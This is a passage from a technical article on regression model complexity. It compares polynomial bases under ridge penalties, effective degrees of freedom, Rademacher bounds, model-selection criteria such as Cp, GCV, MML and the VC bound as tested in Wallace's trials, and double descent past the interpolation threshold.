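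alexshtf (2024), in *Regularization properties of polynomial bases*, tested four bases for polynomials of degree 20: powers of x, Chebyshev polynomials, Legendre polynomials and Bernstein polynomials. The last of these are hump-shaped functions on the interval from 0 to 1,

C(20, j) u^j (1 − u)^(20−j), for j = 0, …, 20

where u = (x + 1)/2. Each fit used 40 random inputs and exact values of a target with a kink. The experiment covered 64 penalty strengths, with 1,000 random samples at each. Without a penalty, all four bases gave wild curves. A penalty of 0.001, added to the sum of squared errors rather than their mean, was enough to tame the fits in Bernstein form and in powers of x. The Chebyshev and Legendre fits stayed wiggly at 0.1, and a penalty of 1 increased their bias without much reducing their variance. Over the whole range of penalties, Bernstein polynomials gave the best trade-off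 between bias and variance.

The post offers no proof, but a calculation accounts for much of the difference. Any polynomial is a sum of Legendre components of different degrees, and higher degrees oscillate faster. The table gives the penalty on a component of fixed average square, relative to the penalty on a constant:

| Degree of component | Legendre form | Bernstein form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
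| 5 | 11 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 21 | 240 |
| 15 | 31 | 360,000 |
| 20 | 41 | 270 billion |

In Bernstein form, ridge regression suppresses fast oscillations almost completely but barely shrinks slow ones. In Legendre form, a penalty strong enough to control the fast oscillations also shrinks the slow ones. Ridge regression also penalises high degrees heavily when the basis is powers of x, because the degree-20 Legendre polynomial, written in that basis, has coefficients as large as 1.5 million.

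The experiment covers one target, and the ranking of the bases can change with the penalty and the data. *Approximating the universal thermal climate index using sparse regression with orthogonal polynomials* (2025) uses the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to zero. The fits failed to converge beyond degree 6 with the standard polynomial basis, but were stable and accurate at every degree tested with Legendre polynomials. The lasso suits targets that need only a few basis functions, and which targets those are depends on the basis.

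The analyst can also set the relative penalties directly, without changing the basis. Hogg and Villar do this for a Fourier basis by multiplying the wave of frequency ω by 1/(s²ω² + 1), where s sets how quickly the factor falls. Penalizing the coefficients of the rescaled waves equally is the same as penalizing the original coefficients in proportion to (s²ω² + 1)², so a wave with sω = 3 has 100 times the penalty of a constant. In their example, this weighting produces a smooth curve from 1,024 functions and 23 data points. Hogg and Villar treat the factors as part of the choice of penalty, although the calculation applies them by rescaling the functions.

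The coordinates also affect how far errors in the data can move a prediction. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tikhonov-Stabilized Bézier Representation Forecasting for Training-free Diffusion Acceleration*, use ridge regression with cubic Bernstein polynomials to predict intermediate results inside an image generator. If α is the penalty on the sum of squared errors, changing the data vector by a distance d changes the prediction at u by at most

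d × √(φ₁(u)² + … + φₘ(u)²)/(2√α)

On the interval from 0 to 1, Bernstein polynomials are never negative and add up to 1, so the square root is at most 1 for any degree. For the orthonormal polynomials of the previous comparison, the square root reaches m at the ends of the interval. The Bernstein form loses this advantage when the model extrapolates. For a cubic at u = 1.5, the square root is 4.9. Zhu and colleagues add a safeguard against extreme extrapolations.

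### Effective degrees of freedom

A penalty makes the fit less flexible without removing any functions. The fitted values are still a matrix times the responses, but the matrix is now

H_λ = Φ(ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀ

Its diagonal entries are again the leverages, and their sum, the trace of H_λ, is the effective degrees of freedom. Let μ₁, …, μₘ be the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ/n, which measure how strongly the functions vary over the training inputs in m perpendicular directions. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares fit in each direction by μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ), so

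effective degrees of freedom = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ)

The effective degrees of freedom equal m at λ = 0 and fall toward zero as λ grows. Suppose a model has three functions with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and λ is 0.1. The three factors are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so the effective degrees of freedom are 1.5, while the VC dimension is 3. Multiplying the weakest function by 10 raises its eigenvalue to 1 and the effective degrees of freedom to 2.3, although the span stays the same.

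For ridge regression, the effective degrees of freedom replace m in the exact formula for the expected gap between training error and error on fresh responses at fixed inputs:

gap = 2σ² × (effective degrees of freedom)/n

With n = 40 and σ² = 0.04, the gap in the example is 0.003, compared with 0.006 for plain least squares. The formula holds for any target, provided the analyst chooses λ without looking at the responses.

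Shrinking the fit also shrinks the target's part of it, so a smaller gap does not guarantee a smaller error. In a direction with factor s, let b² be the average square of the target's component. Ridge regression has an expected squared error of (1 − s)²b² + s²σ²/n there, and least squares has σ²/n. In the example, shrinking reduces the error in the weakest direction only if b² is below 0.0012, and in the strongest direction only if b² is below 0.021. A penalty therefore works best when the directions it shrinks most are those in which the target is weakest, and the effective degrees of freedom do not measure that match.

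The variance part of this error adds up to a second count:

ridge effective dimension = Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²

Multiplying the effective dimension by σ²/n gives the variance of the fit at the training inputs. For least squares, every factor is 1, so the effective dimension and the effective degrees of freedom both equal m. With the three functions above, the effective dimension is 1.08 and the effective degrees of freedom are 1.5. The effective dimension is smaller because squaring reduces every factor that is less than 1.

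*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) extends this effective dimension to neural networks and other models that are not linear in their weights. It first derives an upper bound on how much the prediction at a training input changes, on average, when an independent response replaces the one observed there. This gives an upper bound on the expected gap at fixed inputs, and that bound shrinks with the effective dimension divided by n. For a fixed basis the bound is valid but loose. With normal noise and a target of zero, it is 0.030 for the three-function example, ten times the exact gap. The bound is useful for models that have no exact formula for the gap.

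These counts can differ greatly from VC dimension when a basis contains near-duplicate functions. In *The Entropy Regularization Information Criterion*, Smola, Scholkopf and colleagues consider adding a slightly altered copy of each function. The copies are linearly independent of the originals, so the VC dimension doubles, but the added eigenvalues are tiny. Suppose a function has average square 1, and its copy equals the function plus 0.01 times a perpendicular function that also has average square 1. The two eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.00005. At λ = 0.1, adding the copy raises the effective degrees of freedom only from 0.91 to 0.95.

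For plain least squares, the number of basis functions is the right measure, although Smola and colleagues conclude that simply counting functions may not be a good idea. A copy of a basis function that differs even slightly from the original at the training inputs adds a dimension to the subspace, and so adds σ²/n to the estimation error, as much as any other function. Because the difference is small, the copy's weight is very uncertain, and without a penalty that weight can become large.

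### Rademacher complexity and limits on the weights

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs at the inputs. Assign each of the n inputs a sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the class whose values agree best with them. The complexity is the average of the best agreement,

E[max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢf(xᵢ)]

If the weights can be arbitrarily large, so can the agreement, and the complexity is infinite. Suppose instead that the squared weights add up to at most B². The agreement is a weighted sum whose largest value is B/n times the length of Φᵀs, and averaging over the signs gives

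Rademacher complexity ≤ B√((μ₁ + … + μₘ)/n)

For orthonormal functions, the eigenvalues add up to m on average, so the limit is about B√(m/n). When later functions are smaller, adding them raises the limit much less. For example, if the jth eigenvalue is 1/j² and n = 40, going from 14 to 100 functions raises the limit by 2%, from 0.198B to 0.202B, while the VC dimension rises about sevenfold. Doubling B doubles the limit but leaves the VC dimension unchanged.

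A bound on risk depends on both this complexity and how steeply the loss can change. For squared error, that steepness depends on the largest possible prediction. In orthonormal coordinates with uniform inputs, Fourier functions and polynomials both have a complexity of at most B√(m/n), but the largest prediction is B√m for Fourier functions and Bm for polynomials.

A ridge penalty can limit the size of the weights. When all weights are zero, the ridge objective equals the average squared response, which is at most Y² if the responses lie between −Y and Y. The minimum of the objective is therefore also at most Y². The penalty at the solution cannot exceed this minimum, so the squared weights sum to at most Y²/λ.

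Low, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Function Spaces Without Kernels*, use such a limit for function encoders. These are neural networks that learn a set of basis functions from many related data sets. Afterwards the functions stay fixed, and each new data set determines only the weights, by ridge regression. If every function lies between −R and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

risk ≤ training error + 2Y²R√(m/(nλ)) × (R√(m/λ) + 1) × (2 + √(ln(1/δ)/2))

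Apart from constants and the confidence term, the gap is of order Y²R²m/(λ√n). Doubling the number of functions roughly doubles the gap, and halving it takes four times as much data. A larger λ also reduces the gap but may raise the training error.

At realistic sample sizes the bound can still be uninformative. With n = 40, m = 14, Y = R = 1, λ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the gap is 155, while predicting zero everywhere has a risk of at most 1. Reducing the gap to 0.1 takes about 96 million data points. The theorem assumes only that each function is at most R in size, so the bound does not tighten when later functions are smaller or when the functions are correlated.

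Smola and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the observed inputs in bounds for classification. They count how many functions it takes to approximate every member of a class with limited weights, and near-duplicate functions barely change this number. In their experiments, the resulting bounds were about 100 times tighter than earlier VC-type bounds but still too loose to predict the error.

### What each measure depends on

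None of the measures in the table depends on the target or the noise variance, so estimating or bounding risk also requires other information, such as the training error, the noise variance or an assumption about the target.

| Measure | Depends on the inputs? | Depends on coordinates or penalty? | Estimate or bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis size m | No | No | Exact estimation error of least squares at fixed inputs, if the columns are independent; lower limit on worst-case excess risk at random inputs |
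| VC dimension h | Only on which inputs are possible | No | Upper limit on risk across distributions, given limits on large errors |
| Distribution of leverage | Yes | Not for least squares | Exact excess risk of least squares at new inputs, if the target lies in the model |
| Largest sum of squares K | Yes | No | Condition for stability, which leads to an upper limit on average excess risk |
| Effective degrees of freedom | Yes | Yes | Exact expected gap at fixed inputs, from which one can estimate error there |
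| Ridge effective dimension | Yes | Yes | Exact variance at fixed inputs for a fixed basis; upper limit on the expected gap for nonlinear models |
| Rademacher complexity | Yes | Yes, through the limit on the weights | Upper limit on risk |

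## Choosing the basis size: VC bounds tested against other criteria

Because the analyst does not know the target function or the noise, they compute an estimate of the risk, or an upper bound on it, for each m and choose the m with the lowest value. Vapnik calls this structural risk minimisation (SRM) when it is done with a VC bound. Other selection criteria use much the same data but rest on different assumptions.

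### The rules and what they assume

In the table, T is the training error of the least-squares fit with m functions.

| Rule | Quantity to minimise | Needs σ²? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows' Cp | T + 2σ²m/n | Yes | New responses come at the old inputs |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | T + (ln n)σ²m/n | Yes | Normal noise, large n, true model on the list |
| Final prediction error (FPE) | T(1 + m/n)/(1 − m/n) | No | n is much larger than m |
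| Generalised cross-validation (GCV) | T/(1 − m/n)² | No | Leverage is roughly even |
| Practical VC bound | T/(1 − √(m/n − (m/n) ln(m/n) + (ln n)/(2n))) | No | Tuned constants replace the proved ones |
| Minimum message length (MML) | Length of a message encoding the model and the data | No | Normal noise, weights of similar size |
| Held-out data | Mean squared error on examples kept out of the fit | No | Independent examples from one distribution |

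Cp adds to the training error T the exact expected gap between training and prediction error at fixed inputs. With normal noise of known variance, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) always selects the same model as Cp. When the noise variance is unknown, the usual form of AIC is n ln T + 2m. As m approaches n, T falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so the criterion is lowest for a model that fits the data exactly, unless the analyst limits the candidates to smaller models. The corresponding form of BIC has the same flaw.

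BIC replaces the 2 in Cp with ln n, which is larger than 2 when n is 8 or more. It also has a different aim, which is to recover the true model, and according to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia it does so as n grows. This is useful when one of the candidates is true, but the model that predicts best from 40 points may be much smaller than the true one.

FPE is Cp with an estimate in place of the noise variance σ². If the model contains the target function, T/(1 − m/n) is an unbiased estimate of σ², and substituting it into Cp gives FPE = T(1 + m/n)/(1 − m/n).

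GCV simplifies leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model n times, each time omitting one example and predicting it from the rest. For least squares, a single fit is enough. As Rosset and Tibshirani explain, the error on an omitted example equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is its leverage:

leave-one-out error = (1/n) Σᵢ ((yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))/(1 − ℓᵢ))²

A point with leverage 0.9 therefore has its squared residual multiplied by 100. GCV replaces every leverage with the average, m/n, so it gives such points no extra weight.

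MML, which Chris Wallace developed with David Boulton in the 1960s, treats model selection as data compression. The first part of a message contains the weights and the noise level, and the second encodes each response as a deviation from the fitted curve. Extra functions shorten the second part but lengthen the first. In *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model* (1997), Wallace writes polynomials in orthonormal form and treats each weight as a normal variable with mean zero and variance u², where u² is the average squared response divided by m + 1. A weight of size a then adds a²/(2u²) nits to the message, where a nit is the natural-logarithm version of a bit. This penalty on large weights matters a great deal in the trials below.

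Testing on held-out data requires the fewest assumptions, but it leaves fewer examples for fitting and gives noisy estimates. If 10 of 40 examples are held out and prediction errors are normally distributed, the measured error has a standard deviation of 45% of the true risk. According to the UBC slides, cross-validation tends to select too high a degree, because a search over many candidates is likely to pick one that scores well by chance.

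### The rules applied to the running example

The next table applies each rule to the expected training errors from the 100-function example, for the original 40 data points and for 160. For MML it also uses average values of the weights and of the matrix ΦᵀΦ. The held-out rule trains on three quarters of the data, selects m on the rest, and refits on all the data.

| Rule | m at n = 40 | Risk | m at n = 160 | Risk |
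|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 14 | 0.119 | 38 | 0.065 |
| MML | 7 or 8 | 0.141 or 0.133 | 18 | 0.076 |
| Practical VC bound | 8 | 0.133 | 22 | 0.071 |
| Held-out quarter | 11 | 0.121 | 31 | 0.066 |
| Leave-one-out | 13 | 0.119 | 38 | 0.065 |
| GCV | 14 | 0.119 | 38 | 0.065 |
| BIC, known noise | 14 | 0.119 | 24 | 0.069 |
| Cp, known noise | 23 | 0.146 | 46 | 0.066 |
| FPE | 26 | 0.171 | 53 | 0.068 |

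GCV finds the best basis size at both sample sizes. BIC also finds it at n = 40, but only by coincidence, since at n = 160 it selects 24 functions when 38 would be best. Cp and FPE select far too many functions at n = 40, but the resulting increase in prediction error nearly disappears at n = 160. The VC bound and MML select too few functions at both sample sizes.

This table shows the m each rule would choose if the training error always equalled its average. In practice the training error fluctuates, and so does the selected m. A model near the threshold does far worse than one that is a few functions too small. A rule that errs toward small models on average is less likely to land near the threshold by chance, so its caution can help on real data even where it looks excessive in the table.

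### Why Cp and FPE select too many functions

At m = 23, the average value of Cp is 0.071, while the true risk is 0.146. The Rosset and Tibshirani decomposition shows where the missing 0.075 comes from. Moving from old inputs to new ones adds variance, because the fitted curve is less stable between the training points than at them. For normal inputs the extra variance is exactly

σ²m(m + 1)/(n(n − m − 1))

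which is 0.035 here. The other 0.040 is extra bias. At the training inputs the fit partly adapts to the functions it omits, and this adaptation does harm elsewhere. Both terms grow rapidly as m approaches n, but the penalty in Cp grows by the same 2σ²/n with every function.

Rosset and Tibshirani propose RCp, which adds the extra variance to Cp. In the running example, RCp selects 15 functions, with 14 scoring almost the same, so its choice is nearly perfect. But it still underestimates the risk at 15 functions, giving 0.086 instead of 0.119, because it leaves out the extra bias. In their simulations with 100 data points and 50 variables, RCp was by far the most accurate estimate of risk when the target lay inside the model. When the target was nonlinear, its mean squared error was up to ten times that of leave-one-out cross-validation.

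If the noise variance is also unknown, substituting the usual estimate into RCp gives

T × n(n − 1)/((n − m)(n − m − 1))

John Tukey proposed this criterion, called Sp, in 1967. For large samples it is close to GCV. In the running example, its average equals the true risk at every m up to 38, even though the model omits part of the target. The omitted functions are independent of the included ones and act as noise, so an estimate of the noise variance includes their contribution. Using the known σ² instead can make the risk estimate worse, because σ² leaves out this extra noise.

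Rosset and Tibshirani calculate that having to estimate σ² multiplies the variance of the risk estimate by about 1/(1 − m/n)⁴ when the sample is large and the model contains the target. The factor is 16 when m is half of n. Even so, Sp was slightly more accurate than leave-one-out cross-validation in nearly all their simulations. It failed in one case with ten normal inputs and an extremely nonlinear target, where the bias did not behave like noise.

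FPE has the same weakness as Cp, for a different reason. It is meant for new inputs, but its estimation error term, σ²m/n, is accurate only when m is much smaller than n. *Fixed and Random Covariance Regression Analyses* (2025) finds that a version of Cp for models of covariance, rather than of the mean, can also underestimate the error when inputs are random, and derives a corrected version.

### Wallace's polynomial trials

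At a 1996 conference, Vladimir Cherkassky, Filip Mulier and Vapnik reported that the practical VC bound gave more reliable predictions than the classical criteria when choosing the degree of a polynomial. Wallace repeated the comparison and added MML. The main target was a squared sine wave with two humps, rising from 0 to 1. For each combination of sample size and noise, Wallace generated 1,000 data sets with uniformly random inputs, fitted polynomials up to degree 20 by least squares, and applied every rule to the same fits. The score was the average squared distance from the noise-free target at new inputs, which is the excess risk.

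One condition had 30 data points and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. Wallace defines this as a ratio of variances, but the printed noise levels correspond to a ratio of standard deviations: 0.061 for the noise against 0.612 for the target's root-mean-square value. The noise was therefore weak. The excess risks were:

| | MML | VC bound | GCV | FPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.019 | 0.229 | 0.670 | 1.192 |
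| Median | 0.0047 | 0.0043 | 0.0053 | 0.0099 |
| 95th percentile | 0.075 | 0.324 | 0.991 | 3.685 |
| Largest of 1,000 | 2.2 | 92.2 | 106.6 | 106.6 |

On a typical data set, the VC bound was slightly better than the other three criteria. But its mean error was twelve times that of MML because it had very large errors on a few data sets, the worst of which contributed 40% of that mean. On average, it also did worse than the simplest possible model, which always predicts the average response and has an expected excess risk of about 0.13.

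The 1996 report showed error percentiles only up to the 95th, and Wallace argues that this hid the very large errors. Much of the original result still held in the replication. With scarce data, the VC bound had lower mean and median errors than GCV and FPE. With 100 points and a noise standard deviation of 0.306, its mean error was 0.014, close to MML's 0.012, while GCV and FPE both had means above 0.3.

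Wallace's trials give little evidence of how standard BIC would have performed, because Wallace used half of ln n where the standard formula has ln n. Substituting the estimated noise variance into that formula gives a multiplier of 1 + (ln n)(m/n)/(1 − m/n), and FPE has a 2 in place of ln n. Half of ln n is below 2 until n reaches 55, so Wallace's version was more permissive than FPE in the small samples, where the standard version would have been stricter. Its mean error at n = 30 was 1.242, slightly worse than FPE's.

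With 100 data points from the squared sine, the VC bound beat MML only when the noise standard deviation was at least twice the target's root-mean-square value. At those noise levels, it nearly always selected a constant or a straight line. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 4.7, its mean excess risk was 0.355, against 0.640 for MML. A constant has an expected excess risk of about 0.347, of which 0.125 is approximation error and 0.222 is estimation error. So the VC bound did better because it selected models too simple to fit the humps, which was the right choice with so much noise.

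The same tendency to select simple models increased error when data were plentiful. For a V-shaped target with 900 noisy points, the VC bound selected degree 3 in 882 of 1,000 data sets and had a mean error of 0.0040, compared with 0.0026 for GCV and FPE. It also did slightly worse than both on a logarithmic target with 300 points. Wallace concludes that the classical criteria remain reasonable when data are plentiful.

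### Why the rare failures are so large

The failures depended on the data set as well as the degree chosen. For the logarithmic target with 20 points, the VC bound selected degree 8 in 116 data sets, with a mean error of 2.32, while MML selected it in 69, with a mean error of 0.046. Both rules chose from the same fits, so MML must have avoided degree 8 on the data sets where it produced very large errors.

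Such data sets are fairly common when inputs are drawn uniformly at random. With 30 points, there is a 39% chance that at least one end of the interval has no points in its outermost twentieth. A polynomial can then fit the training points closely but swing far from the true curve in the gap. The VC bound, GCV and FPE do not reflect this risk, because they depend only on T, m and n, and not on where the inputs lie.

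MML avoids the problem because large weights lengthen the message. In orthonormal form, the squared weights add up to the curve's average square over the interval. A curve with an excess risk of 92 must have an average square of at least 81, although the average squared response was only about 0.38. Stating this curve with nine weights would add more than 1,000 nits to the message. With 30 data points, reducing the estimated noise variance a thousandfold would shorten the message by only about 100 nits, so MML will not select such a curve.

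Viswanathan, Yang and Whangbo (2005) extended the trials to six targets and 10,000 data sets per condition, and MML again generally did better. When the VC method failed badly, the variance of the selected polynomial was orders of magnitude larger than the average squared response. An analyst could catch these cases by plotting the curve, and clipping the predictions to the range of the responses would remove nearly all of the excess error. The differences in mean error therefore reflect the use of unclipped polynomials more than the choice of degree on ordinary data.

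They also tested the bound as a guarantee, with a nominal failure rate of 12.5%. For any fixed degree, the risk exceeded the bound no more often than that. But for the degree that the method selected, the violation rate reached 96.5% in an experiment with ten data points. Some increase is expected, because choosing the lowest of several bounds favours those that are too low, but an increase this large is hard to explain that way. With ten points the formula is finite only for degrees 0 to 3, and if each of those four bounds fails at most 12.5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is no more than 50%. The program's handling of degrees without a finite bound may be responsible.

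### A correction from the eigenvalues of the inputs

In 2002, Olivier Chapelle, Vapnik and Yoshua Bengio proposed a criterion that does take the positions of the inputs into account. Kawakita and Takeuchi (2016), in *A Note on Model Selection for Small Sample Regression*, describe its derivation. Let Ĉ be ΦᵀΦ/n, the matrix of average products of the functions over the training inputs, and let C be the same matrix for the whole input distribution. The criterion is

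T × (1 + Tr(CĈ⁻¹)/n)/(1 − m/n)

where Tr is the trace. The derivation treats everything outside the model, meaning noise and omitted functions together, as a single noise term with variance τ² that is independent of the included functions. The expected training error is then τ²(1 − m/n), and for given training inputs the risk is τ²(1 + Tr(CĈ⁻¹)/n). Dividing one by the other cancels τ², so the analyst does not need to know the noise or the target. Only C is missing, and extra inputs without responses, which are often cheap, are enough to estimate it.

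For orthonormal functions, C is the identity matrix and the trace is the sum of 1/μⱼ over the eigenvalues of Ĉ. If every eigenvalue is 1, the sum is m and the criterion reduces to FPE. If the inputs hardly determine some combination of the functions, the corresponding eigenvalue is small. At n = 40, a single eigenvalue of 0.01 adds 2.5 to the numerator, which is enough to rule out most models. FPE, GCV and the VC bound could not detect such poorly determined combinations in Wallace's trials.

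The independence assumption holds exactly in the running example, where the criterion's multiplier, averaged over the inputs, equals that of Sp, and the criterion selects 14 functions. For polynomials in one variable, the assumption holds only approximately, because the omitted part of the target depends on the same x as the included functions.

Kawakita and Takeuchi found a mistake in the original derivation, which starts from a formula for orthonormal functions and then uses a matrix theorem to bring in the extra inputs. The theorem guarantees a change of coordinates that turns C into the identity and makes Ĉ diagonal. The derivation also requires the diagonal entries to be the eigenvalues of the original Ĉ, which is generally false. If it were true, the extra inputs would have no effect on the result.

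The final formula still holds, because a direct derivation gives CĈ⁻¹ without assuming orthonormal functions. The remaining criticism is that the original method uses all the extra inputs to estimate C and only the n training inputs to estimate the inverse matrix, which is much harder to estimate. Kawakita and Takeuchi instead divide extra inputs into batches of size n, invert the matrix for each batch and average the results. In their experiments, the modified criteria often did better than the original and otherwise did about as well. The modified criteria also matched or beat ADJ, a criterion by Dale Schuurmans that also uses extra inputs and had often outperformed the original.

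The original choice of using the training inputs still has an advantage, because it estimates the risk for the inputs the analyst actually has. Averaging over batches estimates the risk for a typical set of inputs, so it partly hides the effect of an unlucky gap in the analyst's own set.

### The 2003 dispute

The best-known disagreement over the VC method began with the 2001 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. In a two-page comparison of SRM with AIC and BIC, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman found AIC better at prediction and judged that SRM "performs poorly overall".

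Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, attributed this conclusion to methodological errors, especially a loose interpretation of SRM. In their own trials, SRM predicted better than AIC on every data set, and about as well as BIC.

That ranking agrees with the running example at n = 40. AIC with known noise is the same as Cp, which selects 23 functions and has a risk 23% above the minimum. BIC and the VC bound are both within 12% of the minimum. This is weaker evidence for the VC bound in particular, because BIC gives a similar result by multiplying the penalty in Cp by about 1.8.

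Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003) replied in *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"*. They acknowledged "careless errors" in the original simulation and said that they had apparently not applied SRM in the optimal way. They had given their code to Cherkassky and Ma, who pointed out some of the errors. They rejected the charge that they had contrived examples to make SRM look bad. Later printings of their book call the performance of SRM "mixed".

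The comparison was difficult partly because it needed a value for the VC dimension, h, for subset selection and k-nearest-neighbour regression as well as for linear models. For a fixed basis of m functions, h is m. When the best 14 functions are chosen from 100, h can be several times larger than 14. Nearest-neighbour regression has no agreed formula for h, so Cherkassky and Ma proposed a new one. The choice of h can considerably change which model is selected, so a poor result may be due more to the value of h than to the bound.

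### How far the trials test VC theory

These trials tested the practical form of the VC bound, whose constants Vapnik justified by the form's success on similar small benchmarks. They did not test the proved bound, which is infinite for every basis at n = 40 and so cannot rank the candidates. Good results on further polynomials support the choice of constants but are weak evidence for the theory that suggested the formula.

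For a fixed basis, the VC bound also has no information that GCV and FPE lack. All three multiply the training error by a function of m and n, and they differ only in how fast that function grows:

| m at n = 40 | FPE | GCV | True ratio of expected risk to training error | VC bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 4.06 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 18.1 |
| 28 | 5.67 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 474 |

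GCV follows the true ratio closely, while the VC bound is far above it. The VC bound's advantage in small samples comes from its steep growth, which keeps the selected m away from the threshold. Any other multiplier that grew as quickly would have the same effect, whether or not it came from VC theory. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* makes the related theoretical point that any approximate upper limit on error, including one calculated from the data, can serve as a complexity penalty with a performance guarantee.

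The failures do not refute the theory either. With 30 points, the practical form has a nominal failure rate of 18%, and a VC bound does not limit how large the error can be when the bound fails. The proved version also depends on the tail condition, which limits how concentrated a function's squared errors can be in rare cases. A polynomial that shoots up near one end has the kind of concentration this condition is meant to limit. If all its squared error were spread evenly over 1% of the interval, the tail ratio τ for p = 3 would be 22, but the practical form replaces the whole tail factor with 1.

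In *A Note on the Comparison of Polynomial Selection Methods*, Viswanathan and Wallace (1999) found that MML again predicted better than two versions of SRM, and they took the results as raising questions about SRM itself. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that MML avoided the worst errors because it used the size of the responses and the layout of the inputs, which the VC formula ignores. Wallace also helped to invent MML, and Vapnik took part in the 1996 trials, so each side's method did best in its own tests.

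On a fixed basis, the VC dimension h equals the number of functions m, so no experiment can show whether it is a better measure of complexity than a count of the functions. A better test would use models for which VC dimension differs from the number of weights, as in subset selection, with its value fixed before the results are seen.

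## More basis functions than data points

The selection rules compared so far choose among bases with fewer functions than data points. When m > n, infinitely many sets of weights give zero training error, so least squares has no single solution. With the usual way of choosing among them, risk can fall again as m grows.

### The minimum-norm solution

The interpolation threshold is the basis size at which the model first fits the training data exactly, which is m = 40 in the running example. Past it, the condition Φw = y gives n equations for m unknown weights. Take one data point with response 10 and two functions whose values there are 3 and 4. The weights must satisfy 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 10, so (2, 1), (10, −5) and (1.2, 1.6) all fit exactly. Their squares add up to 5, 125 and 4. The third pair is the minimum-norm solution, since no other exact fit has a smaller sum of squares. In general, it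 is

ŵ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y

This vector is a weighted sum of the rows of Φ. Any other exact fit equals this vector plus a nonzero vector v with Φv = 0. Since v is perpendicular to every row of Φ, it is also perpendicular to this vector, so adding it increases the squared length by ‖v‖².

Common fitting methods produce this solution without being designed to. Ridge regression approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest, also reaches it when the weights start at zero. Each step adds a weighted sum of the rows of Φ, so the weight vector never gains a component perpendicular to those rows.

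### Signal missed, omitted functions and noise

Belkin and colleagues extend the Breiman–Freedman formula to the minimum-norm solution. Let s_m be the sum of the squared weights of the included functions and r_m that of the omitted ones. For independent standard normal functions and m of at least n + 2,

risk = s_m(1 − n/m) + r_m(1 + n/(m − n − 1)) + σ²(1 + n/(m − n − 1))

The three terms are the signal that the fit misses, the effect of the omitted functions, and the effect of noise.

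To derive them, write the responses as y = Φw + η, where w holds the true weights of the included functions and η combines the omitted functions with the noise. The fitted weights are then

ŵ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Φw + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹η

The first part is the projection of w onto the n-dimensional space that the rows of Φ span. The data contain no information about the rest of w, and the minimum-norm solution sets it to zero. Because the functions are independent and normal, the rows are equally likely to point in any direction in the m-dimensional weight space. The projection therefore has, on average, n/m of the squared length of w, and the fit misses the remaining 1 − n/m.

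The second part is the error that η causes. It lies in the span of the rows, perpendicular to the missed signal, so the two squared lengths add. Its average squared length is (r_m + σ²) times the average trace of (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹. The calculation for m below n applies again with rows and columns exchanged, so each of the n diagonal entries averages 1/(m − n − 1) and the trace averages n/(m − n − 1). The new example's own noise and omitted terms contribute the 1 in each bracket.

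With n = 40, D = 100 and σ² = 0.04, the formula gives the following values. The first four columns of results are for functions in order of decreasing weight.

| Basis size m | Signal missed | Omitted functions | Noise | Risk, largest first | Average risk, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.047 | 0.341 | 1.640 | 2.03 | 25.4 |
| 45 | 0.110 | 0.081 | 0.440 | 0.631 | 6.54 |
| 53 | 0.244 | 0.023 | 0.173 | 0.440 | 2.34 |
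| 60 | 0.332 | 0.012 | 0.124 | 0.469 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.499 | 0.003 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.886 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The noise term falls because additional functions make the rows more distinct, so smaller weights can reproduce the noise. But adding functions also makes the fit recover less of the signal, only 40% of its squared weight at m = 100.

When the largest functions are added first, risk falls to 0.119 at m = 14, rises to infinity around m = 40, falls to a second minimum of 0.440 at m = 53, and then rises again. With all 100 functions it is 0.667, more than five times the lowest risk. When functions are added in random order, the average risk past the threshold is 0.24 + 25.2/(m − 41), which falls with every added function. The best model below the threshold is the empty one, with a risk of 1.04. The average risk is lower than that from m = 73 onward and is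 lowest when all 100 functions are used.

Belkin and colleagues give the general condition for this result. When functions are added in random order and D is above n + 1, using all D functions gives the lowest average risk if the ratio of signal to noise variance exceeds D/(D − n − 1). In the example, the ratio is 25, which exceeds the required 1.69. They conclude that an analyst who cannot tell which functions matter may do best to use them all, but an analyst who can tell should still look for the best small model.

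Trevor Hastie, Andrea Montanari and others showed in 2019 that a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. Their large-sample formula implies that the best penalty lowers the risk at m = 40 from infinity to about 0.25 when the largest functions come first. At m = 100, the best penalty lowers the risk only from 0.667 to 0.664, because the main problem there is missed signal.

### Earlier sightings of the peak

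In 2019, Belkin, Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal introduced the name "double descent" for risk that falls, peaks near the threshold and falls again. They demonstrated the pattern in neural networks and random forests as well as in regression. Loog, Viering and colleagues replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) that researchers had known of the peak for decades. F. Vallet and colleagues showed it experimentally in 1989, for classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression, and Manfred Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical account in 1990. In 2000, Robert Duin published curves on real data, plotted against the number of features, that closely resemble those published in 2019.

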